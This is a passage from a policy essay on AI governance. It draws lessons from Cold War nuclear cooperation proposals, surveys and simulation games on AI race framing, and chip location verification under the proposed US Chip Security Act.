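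Zaidi and Dafoe describe the limits of the comparison with AI. Private companies build most AI, and nuclear activity is easier for outsiders to verify than AI activity. More nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

### Atoms for Peace, 1953

The next offer, which President Eisenhower made in December 1953, dropped the penalties and emphasized a reward. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other bomb material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. This was benefit-sharing, which means giving other states part of what a technology yields, usually in return for accepting limits.

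The offer was competitive from the beginning. The United States had far more bomb material than the Soviet Union, so equal donations would have taken a larger share of the Soviet stockpile. Eisenhower noted in his diary two days after the speech that his country could give two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve its relative position. He also believed the proposal might open a path to wider talks, and nothing in the diary suggests he saw a conflict between the two aims. Soviet officials objected that the scheme would leave the arsenals intact, but within two years they were offering reactors to their own allies.

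The joint pool came to little, and the IAEA never became a large supplier of fuel. Most American help went through agreements with individual countries, which let Washington choose who benefited. The worst known result came in India. Canada had supplied a research reactor and the United States the heavy water to run it, on India's promise to use them peacefully. India used plutonium from that reactor in the device it exploded in 1974, which it described as a peaceful nuclear explosion. The deal was made before any serious inspection system existed.

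The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann used statistics to compare how much civil nuclear cooperation countries had received with whether they later sought weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he found that countries that received help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This was true even of help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. The likely reason is that already having trained people and equipment makes a weapons programme cheaper, so leaders are more tempted to start one in a crisis.

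But suppliers don't hand out reactors at random. A second study by Fuhrmann, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, examined more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000. It found that suppliers act strategically, to strengthen allies and fellow democracies and to help what Fuhrmann calls the enemies of their enemies. A country in the last group has a dangerous enemy by definition, so it might have wanted a bomb even without the help. Some governments may also have asked for civil help because they already wanted weapons. Researchers can adjust for recorded conflicts, but not for every fear that governments kept private.

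The risk is also small in absolute terms. By 2000 nine countries had built nuclear weapons, and three of them, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had done so before Atoms for Peace began. So the thousands of cooperation agreements could have contributed to at most six arsenals. Civil help might have made a country several times more likely to seek a bomb and still left the chance low.

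Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, challenged Fuhrmann in the journal that had published his first article. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) takes the opposite view to Fuhrmann's in its title. A good argument for that view is that a country with a civil programme has more foreign engineers and inspectors around to notice something odd, and it can lose its fuel supply if they do. Civil nuclear help could make a bomb both easier to build and harder to hide. If so, it makes sense for suppliers to attach inspections to the help before they deliver it. In India's case, they attached them too late.

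Later agreements and programs reused much of Atoms for Peace. The IAEA's inspectors went on to check compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The idea of a shared fuel pool also returned on a small scale in 2017, when the agency opened a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. Designers of AI benefit-sharing schemes often borrow from the treaty's bargain.

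### Open Skies, 1955 and 1992

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, Eisenhower suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them. According to a later account in Time, the flights would have covered all military installations, including nuclear ones.

The plan would have placed the same obligations on both sides but affected them very unequally. Anyone could already buy maps and aerial photographs of much of the United States, whereas the Soviet Union relied on secrecy, partly to conceal how few long-range bombers it had. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower the same day that the plan amounted to spying. Coe and Vaynman's model would predict such a refusal, since pictures that prove compliance also help an attacker choose targets.

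Khrushchev's suspicion was reasonable. The Central Intelligence Agency's U-2 spy plane first flew within weeks of the summit and began crossing Soviet territory in 1956, so Washington could get the pictures without an agreement and enjoy the publicity if Moscow refused. Some of Eisenhower's advisers expected a refusal, and historians still disagree about how much he hoped Moscow would accept. The offer did little visible harm. It linked aerial inspection with espionage in Soviet eyes, but the U-2 flights would have done that anyway, especially after Soviet forces shot one down in 1960.

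Satellites then made the argument less important. The two countries were soon photographing each other from space, and in their 1972 arms treaties they promised not to interfere with this monitoring. President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed a treaty on it in 1992.

The new version removed much of the old one's inequality. It limited camera resolution to a level that any member could match and required equipment that all of them could buy. The host country could inspect the aircraft, put its own people on board, or insist on using its own plane. Other members could obtain the pictures, so states without satellites benefited too. The proposal had looked like espionage in 1955, and it became acceptable largely because the drafters evened out the equipment, though the Cold War was also over by then.

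The members flew more than 1,500 missions, but equal equipment didn't guarantee good faith. The United States withdrew in 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border and had refused one over a military exercise. Russia followed in 2021, saying that the remaining NATO members would not promise to withhold the pictures from the United States. Both countries had good satellites of their own, so they lost less than smaller members did, and the prospect of losing access did little to keep them from leaving.

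### The zero option, 1981

In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the planned deployment of 572 American medium-range missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. The Soviet Union had already deployed hundreds, while the United States had none in Europe and would not start deploying them there for another two years.

West German Social Democrats had talked of a "zero solution" in the hope of keeping the American missiles out. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who distrusted arms control, then championed the idea inside the administration. The Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, objected that the Soviet Union would never accept it. Many observers concluded that the proposal was attractive because a Soviet refusal would help European governments defend the deployment to voters. This matches the capture route in which a government makes an offer it wants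 its rival to refuse.

Moscow refused the zero option. In 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately sketched a compromise that would have left each side with a small number of launchers, and both governments turned it down. If the zero option did harm, it was most likely by making this compromise harder to accept, because a partial deal can look like surrender after a demand for everything. But Moscow rejected the compromise too, so it may never have been available. Soviet negotiators left the talks in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive.

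Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the Soviet demand to count British and French missiles, and early in 1987 he stopped tying the issue to Reagan's plans for missile defence. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, both out of office by then, warned that such a deal would weaken Western Europe's defence, but Washington found it hard to reject its own proposal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went beyond the original offer by also covering shorter-range missiles and adding detailed inspections. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty.

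Supporters of the deployment say it worked because it gave the United States missiles to trade by 1987. Others credit Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce the cost and danger of the rivalry. Both explanations can be true, and in either case the 1981 offer was not enough by itself. But a willing leader could accept it quickly because it named a simple limit that was equal for both sides, whereas Baruch's plan depended on a sequence that favoured one of them. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. Its inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

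### Locks and test sites

Rivals have sometimes shared narrower kinds of information. Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. His officials soon described the principle in public, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, but they kept the designs secret. Soviet weapons later had controls too, but it is unclear how much the American example influenced them.

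The locks also had a competitive use, because they made it easier for the United States to keep nuclear weapons on its allies' territory, which Moscow strongly opposed. But a lock on an American weapon made an unauthorised launch less likely, and that protected Soviet cities even if the Soviet Union did nothing in return. One-sided adoption therefore leaves the rival better off, which is true of few clauses in a cooperation proposal. Sharing the hardware is more delicate than sharing the idea. Pakistani officials, for example, worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

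The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 grew out of a dispute over how to measure nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but neither country had ratified it. The Reagan administration suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit and said that earthquake sensors could not show whether it had. It wanted to lower a cable into a hole close to each bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it does so shows the size of the explosion. Soviet officials preferred the sensors. Arms control advocates in the United States suspected that the administration was demanding the cable to avoid talks on banning all tests.

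The two governments tried both methods. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Instruments that close to a bomb could reveal something about its design, so the later rules provided for devices to block unwanted signals. The governments agreed on detailed verification in 1990, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December.

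The exchange posed little risk to anyone worried about capture. Each side let the other observe one explosion, both within a month, and either could have stopped after the first. Critics could fairly say that the result made continued testing more respectable, since the treaty still allowed explosions of up to 150 kilotons. But working at each other's test sites proved useful, and American and Russian weapons laboratories went on to work together on securing nuclear material in the 1990s.

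### The cases compared

| Proposal | Competitive use | What changed | Harm | What others could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal report and Baruch Plan, 1946 | Both sides sought propaganda; Baruch's sequence favoured the United States | Penalties without a veto, an early survey of uranium, more private mining | Little that the plan clearly caused; one call for an ultimatum | An international agency with inspectors, in weaker form |
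| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | The United States sought influence and a better nuclear balance; the Soviet Union copied the aid | Deals between pairs of states largely replaced the joint pool | Help for some weapons programmes, most clearly India's | Inspections, the 1968 bargain, a small fuel reserve |
| Open Skies, 1955 | The United States gained from either answer | By 1992, equal cameras and shared pictures | Little in 1955 | The flights themselves, until 2020–21 |
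| Zero option, 1981 | Some US officials wanted a refusal to justify deployment | Shorter-range missiles and inspections added | Possibly a lost compromise in 1982 | The limit itself, in the 1987 treaty |
| Permissive action links, 1962 | Easier to keep US weapons in allied countries | Governments shared the idea more readily than the hardware | Little known | The principle of locking weapons |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | A disputed method that critics saw as a delaying tactic | Each side tried both methods | Made continued testing more respectable | Measurement rules and working relationships |

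Atoms for Peace did the clearest damage because it gave recipients material and skills they could keep. The Baruch Plan and the zero option produced much cynicism but transferred little that anyone could build with. A government can withdraw an insincere offer or be forced to honor it, but it can't take back a reactor it has supplied. These are only six cases, though, and someone looking for a different pattern could probably find one.

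### What a handful of famous cases cannot show

People remember the Baruch Plan for its ambition and the zero option for its surprising outcome, but hardly anyone remembers the many other disarmament plans that diplomats proposed during the Cold War. Some probably had no effect, and others may have helped a weapons programme through committee work that nobody has studied. If subtle harm leaves fewer records than public failure, the famous cases will make capture look safer than it is. The bias could also run the other way, because plans that governments adopted smoothly may attract less attention from historians.

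Even if the six proposals had been drawn at random, they would be too few to estimate precisely how often such proposals do serious harm. If one of the six had done serious harm, the true share of harmful proposals could lie anywhere between about 1 and 58 per cent, using a standard 90 per cent confidence interval. The cases also aren't independent, because they involve the same two rivals and the same weapon, and officials remembered earlier attempts. In 1972 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published a study called *The Baruch Plan* partly to prepare for the next round of missile talks.

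We also don't know what would have happened without each proposal. If Atoms for Peace had not existed, India might have bought a reactor from another country that wanted its friendship. A more modest offer from Reagan in 1981 might have led to an earlier treaty, or to one that left hundreds of missiles in place. Zaidi and Dafoe treat their own history as a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore recommend studying how officials reacted at each step instead of drawing lessons from how events ended. This is good advice, although records of motives are also incomplete. Haig and Perle served the same president but wanted different things from the same offer, so the question of what "the government" intended may have no answer.

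A better test would start from a full list of the proposals that states made in one forum over a fixed period, including forgotten ones. Researchers would record whether one side adopted part of each plan alone, and what happened to similar weapons that nobody had made a proposal about. That would take years of archival work, and it still wouldn't show how closely nuclear states resemble AI companies.

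## What surveys, experiments and simulation games show about framing

Framing is the choice of how to present an issue, for instance as a shared danger or as a race to win. Archives record what leaders did with a proposal, but not what they would have done if it had described the same danger differently. Researchers can test the effect of framing on the public by giving people different descriptions at random and comparing their answers. Game designers can ask players to run a simulated government and see how they respond to an offer to cooperate.

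### How a danger becomes a matter of national security

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that something becomes a security issue only when somebody with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts the claim. They called this process securitization. It lets leaders do things that ordinary politics would not allow, such as spending without debate or keeping a programme secret. Wæver thought most problems were better handled through ordinary politics, because it leaves room to bargain.

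According to *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), people are harder to persuade about things they have experienced themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters can weigh a frightening story about chatbots against that experience, but nobody has experience of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Warnings about the most advanced AI should therefore meet less resistance than warnings about today's products, and so should whatever a speaker attaches to them.

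The speaker also has to say whose survival is at stake. A scientist who warns that AI could kill everyone speaks for humanity, and the natural response is a common limit. The committee that doubled its budget accepted such a warning but treated it as a threat to the nation instead of humanity. The political scientist Nathan Sears looked to great-power rivalry to explain why the great powers so often fail to act together against threats to all of humanity, since states respond jointly only if the strongest of them agree that the danger is shared. In 1946 Washington and Moscow both described the atomic bomb as a danger to the world, and both continued their bomb programs.

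The office that receives a warning also matters. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, which talk about the threats from AI in increasingly similar ways but govern it very differently. It attributes this gap to the habits of each system's institutions. On this view, a warning that reaches an export-control office is likely to result in an export control.

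Many Americans already associate the danger of AI with foreign governments. Nearly nine in ten adults polled by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025).

### What a single message changes

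The best-known experiment on AI race framing is now history. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and published the results in 2019. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Three of the four groups then read a short news article:

| Message | Content | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | The US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
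| War risk | The arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking |

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

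GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the messages had very little effect. The war-risk message cut agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, and no other effect was clear. The nationalist article did not make people more supportive of military AI, which is mildly reassuring if the worry is that hawks could co-opt a warning with a single headline.

The experiment could not measure the effect of race talk itself, because even the comparison group had read that an arms race was beginning. Musk and Hawking both warned of war, yet only the article quoting Musk changed opinions, so the speaker or some detail of the wording may have mattered more than the argument. Testing three messages on two statements gave six comparisons, and if they were independent, chance alone would produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time. With about 500 people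 in each group, the experiment would usually have missed any effect smaller than about an eighth of a standard deviation.

Answers on cooperation and on more military AI were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and 29 per cent of those who agreed with cooperation also agreed with more military AI. Many people saw no conflict between the two, though those who had read the war-risk message were more likely to see one. GovAI advises explaining the trade-off, and a cooperation proposal could do so with a sentence on why a crash programme would make the agreement harder to reach.

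Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger and newer experiment on the content of proposals. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of invented plans for regulating AI. They randomly varied whether a plan favoured safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. This method, a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature adds to a plan's chance of being chosen.

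Plans that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over plans that put innovation first. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large, and it did not hold in the two countries whose agreement matters most, since Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese preference for safety fell just short of statistical significance. International rules were more popular when the plan concerned warfare, which gives some support to proposals that start with military uses.

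Lundgren and Tallberg also compared ordinary respondents with an "elite" of highly educated, well-paid managers and professionals, and found that the elite cared less about safety. These people are presumably closer to government than the average respondent, but few have held cabinet office. The plans didn't mention a rival, so the experiment is weak evidence of what people would accept in a race.

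*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) is the study that should worry safety advocates most. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. The researchers expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of military AI, but these people were more supportive across six scenarios. Perhaps people who think AI is powerful expect it to be both dangerous and useful in war, or want protection from other countries' systems. The survey measured fear but did not try to create it, so it can't show that a warning would raise support for military AI. It also doesn't back up the assumption that a frightened public will want restraint.

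### Questions with and without a price

American polls on racing China seem to contradict each other, mainly because only some questions ask respondents to weigh winning against its downsides. In spring 2025, researchers asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 per cent chose 10 and 72 per cent chose at least 6, and presents this as strong support for the White House's view of AI as a race. But the question did not ask respondents to weigh leadership against any downside. Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a similar question in June 2026. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent called leadership extremely or very important and 22 per cent said it mattered little or not at all. It also reports that 36 per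 cent thought China was ahead and 12 per cent thought the United States was.

Support for racing drops when survey questions set speed against safety. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten favoured careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

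Other question wordings gave less reassuring results. In a Politico poll in September 2026, 63 per cent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. According to Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), the same people split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. In a CBS News survey of 2,051 adults that month, respondents generally wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

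An earlier poll by Swartz's firm, in March 2025, found majorities for stricter domestic rules and for slowing China's AI development. An agreement under which everyone slows down would satisfy both wishes, but so would regulating at home and holding China back, which requires no agreement.

In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for caution, polled voters on American strategy towards powerful AI. Half wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23 per cent wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. The more popular option shares the aims of a cooperation proposal but leaves all the enforcement to one country.

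The choice between safety and competition may also be partly false. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China began seriously regulating AI in 2021 and has gone on competing. But China's main rules for generative AI were mostly meant to enforce censorship, so they don't show how much strict safety rules would hurt a country's ability to compete.

Governments can ignore what people tell pollsters. In an October 2026 poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. President Trump nonetheless opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage, and 67 per cent of respondents disapproved of his handling of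 AI.

### Players who run governments

Simulation games come a little closer to real decisions. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which four teams usually play the United States, China and a technology company from each country. They compete to build "radically transformative AI", which could change the world as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, the teams choose public or secret actions and divide up their research effort, and a facilitator decides the results, sometimes by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from 2020 to 2024.

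Players often used talk of cooperation competitively. Company teams spent a lot of time persuading both governments that safety mattered while neglecting it in their own research. Some tried to get governments to pay for safety work or coordinate it, so they wouldn't have to bear the cost alone. In one example, the team playing Microsoft signed a treaty not to push AI further until safety research was complete, then secretly pushed it further anyway.

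Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it was complying, and made cheating easier or harder depending on how much work had gone into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Teams that began negotiating only near the end, under time pressure, usually failed to find terms that both states could accept.

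The racing often continued until the last turn, when several teams finished together and dice decided whether their systems were safe. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader first, by hacking or by military force. Governments that took control of their companies and reached an international agreement had the best chance of a good outcome, but this combination was rare and deception sometimes undid it. In almost every game, facilitators offered the winning team a chance to delay its system for safety reasons, and no team took it.

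The players were unusually well informed. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. If people who already know the dangers won't stop once they are close to winning, a warning alone probably won't stop a government.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that an agreement must guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. This fits the models of rivalry, in which a state that doesn't fear domination has less reason to race. Such a guarantee would also be fairly safe if a rival captured it. If only one state promised to leave the other's political system alone, the other would lose nothing, though it might not believe the promise.

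The games can't show how often real governments would behave like this. The designers set the rules so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and three of the designers also ran the sessions and interpreted them. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Players also know roughly when a game will end and don't have to face voters or allies afterwards, so they have little to lose by cheating. Governments rarely know when their dealings with each other will end, but a government might behave more like the players if it came to believe that decisive AI was only months away.

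### From warning to crash programme

Some recent warnings about AI have led to calls for a race. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He warned that nobody yet knew how to control AI much smarter than people, and he predicted that the US government would end up running the effort to build it. In a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he wrote that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake", where a scientist might have warned about the survival of humanity.

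In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Aschenbrenner's essay had reportedly been influential in Washington by then, but it may not have influenced the commission, since the commission's job is to look at China as a competitor. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title.

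*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) responds to the case for a national project, mainly by arguing that racing defeats its own purpose. Rivals could steal the leading models, and a state falling behind, with no treaty to protect its independence, might feel justified in attacking. Second-placed teams in the simulation game Intelligence Rising often felt justified in doing so.

The word "race" can also be used to support almost any policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that at a hearing in May 2025, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". ArcaMax quotes another legislator who cited China's new coal-fired power plants as a reason to fear losing. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks such language is changing how people in both countries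 understand the relationship and increasing mistrust when they most need to cooperate.

Institutions changed too. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States followed with its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts that by the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, a group of governments had agreed to form an international network of such bodies. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation. That autumn the center published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they lagged behind American ones.

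The British change was smaller than it looked, because the institute went on studying how people might lose control of AI. The American change altered the purpose of the work, so that tests designed to find dangers in any model also became a way to compare a rival's products unfavourably with American ones. A new president had taken office by then, which is a more likely cause than anything safety researchers wrote. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes Washington as moving within a year from shared risk management to competition over technology.

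### A competitive frame chosen on purpose

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In March 2025 he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Its three headings are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

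"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a combination of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. It argues that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating the world through AI, and that knowing this should discourage everyone from trying. It calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless states. Competitiveness covers making chips at home and bringing AI into the armed forces.

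Hendrycks explained the approach in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, saying that security officials easily grasp that AI able to cure diseases could also create them, which makes them more receptive to the risks. An argument in their own terms reaches people whom an appeal to humanity might not. The strategy is also more restrained than its headings suggest. Hendrycks said that nonproliferation wasn't mainly about denying AI to other superpowers and that Washington might even coordinate with China on it. He warned that cutting China off from chips entirely could encourage it to invade Taiwan. The strategy also rejects a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because rivals would see it coming and respond.

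Critics of the frame can start with its threat of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, since a state that believes AGI would let its rival dominate has a reason to strike first. They still see a place for carefully designed deterrence. But to decide when to sabotage a rival's AI project, a state has to know how advanced the project is, and AI projects are hard to monitor from outside. A false alarm could start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

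The frame also makes it easier to adopt parts of the plan without the rest. Coordination with China requires China's agreement, but Congress can order more chip factories, more military AI and location reports from exported chips on its own. Hendrycks wanted chipmakers such as Nvidia to build location reporting into their chips so that officials could catch smugglers early. The Chip Security Act concerns this kind of reporting, and some safety advocates supported it.

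## Chip location checks, a verification tool adopted by one side

Location verification is a technical check that an AI chip is where its owner says it is. Of the tools that could verify an AI agreement, it is one of the few that companies have begun to use on a large scale, but the rules that would make it compulsory cover only chips outside the United States. Its history therefore gives some idea of what happens when one side adopts a verification tool without an agreement.

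### How a delay limits a distance

Satellite navigation is poorly suited to locating chips because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. Researchers have mostly turned instead to measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains how this would work.

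Suppose a company in Malaysia buys a thousand chips, and American officials want to know that it hasn't sent them on to China. They set up a trusted computer, called a landmark server, at a known place nearby, such as Singapore. The server sends a chip an unpredictable random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the random number proves that nobody prepared the reply in advance. The server also times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

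Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, and the message has to travel there and back, so

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the server in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip is not in Shenzhen, though it could still be in Indonesia.

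Every extra millisecond of reply time adds 100 km to a chip's possible distance from the server, so a precise check needs a server close by. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* puts the precision at about 50 miles (80 km), which requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). IAPS estimates that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. One large shipment of chips can be worth more than that. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used ordinary Google cloud servers, so the cost might be even lower.

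### Errors and cheating

Most errors make a chip look farther away than it is, because cables take detours, networks get congested, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that the chip is far away, and officials have to repeat the test or send somebody to look. A fast reply is much better evidence that the chip is nearby, because passing the message on to a distant chip would take extra time. But radio links and some newer cables carry signals faster than ordinary fibre does, at nearly 300,000 km a second, and a cautious official who used that figure would have to widen the 1,000 km circle to 1,500 km.

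A cheat would do better to fake the chip's identity than to tamper with the clock. Someone who extracted the secret key could leave a device that impersonates the chip near the server and ship the real chip elsewhere. An owner could also unplug the chip. A missed reply might mean smuggling, a repair or a secure site with no internet connection, so treating every missed reply as a violation would raise many false alarms. The result also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the server and writes the software, which matters a great deal if two rival states are to rely on it.

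Even a perfect check shows only where a chip is. A Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet doesn't break any location rule. An agreement to limit AI training would also need a way to tell what the chip was computing.

### Export control or arms control

The technique dates back to at least 1993, when the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum described "distance-bounding" protocols, which use the timing of replies to set an upper limit on how far away the other party can be.

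In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit brought chip tracking into the discussion of AI agreements with *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper on verifying rules about training large models, including rules between states. Under his scheme, chips would record their work, and inspectors would monitor the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers put much more emphasis on export control in *Secure, Governable Chips*, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Later that year *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written by Asher Brass and Aarne for IAPS, developed the delay method mainly to catch smugglers.

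On this evidence, the Chip Security Act is not a clear case of competitive capture. The people who developed the delay check for AI chips intended it for export officials, and Congress took up roughly what they recommended. Treaty researchers had helped spread the idea of counting chips, but officials who license exports had an obvious reason to want to know where the chips went, and would probably have asked for tracking without any treaty literature. Treaty research has also borrowed from export control, as the 2025 papers on verifying agreements treat export-control tools as something to build on.

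Even so, the result looks like the first route to capture, in which one side adopts the checks but drops the reciprocity. Which think tank first suggested the checks will matter little to a Chinese official who receives a proposal for mutual ones next year.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

Tom Cotton, a Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the bill on 8 May 2025. A week later, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) with seven co-sponsors, four of them Democrats.

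Cotton's text, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), was the stricter one. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before it was exported or transferred abroad. Commerce would also have had to study ways to check what a chip is computing and to change how illegally acquired chips work, and then require whichever extra methods it judged appropriate.

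The House version became looser. An August amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) still required location verification but gave the Commerce Department a year to impose it. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a fuller version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as an amendment to a larger bill. It made delay checks one option alongside audits and company certificates.

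| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main rule | 180 days | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved way to detect diversion, such as audits, certificates from a US company, or delay checks |
| Remote shutdown | Commerce must study ways to modify illegally acquired chips | Commerce has no duty to require it |
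| Changes to hardware | No exclusion | No duty to require them for location checks |
| Record of exported chips | Commerce may record each chip's location and user | The same |
| Chips inside the United States | Outside the requirement | Expressly excluded |
| Waiver | None | Allowed if the rule unduly burdens US competitiveness and meets other conditions |

The record of exported chips is the foreign half of the registry in the hypothetical three-clause proposal. The registry was the clause that did worst when only one state adopted it. The amendment explicitly excludes the American half, so the result is much like a mutual registry with the reciprocity removed.

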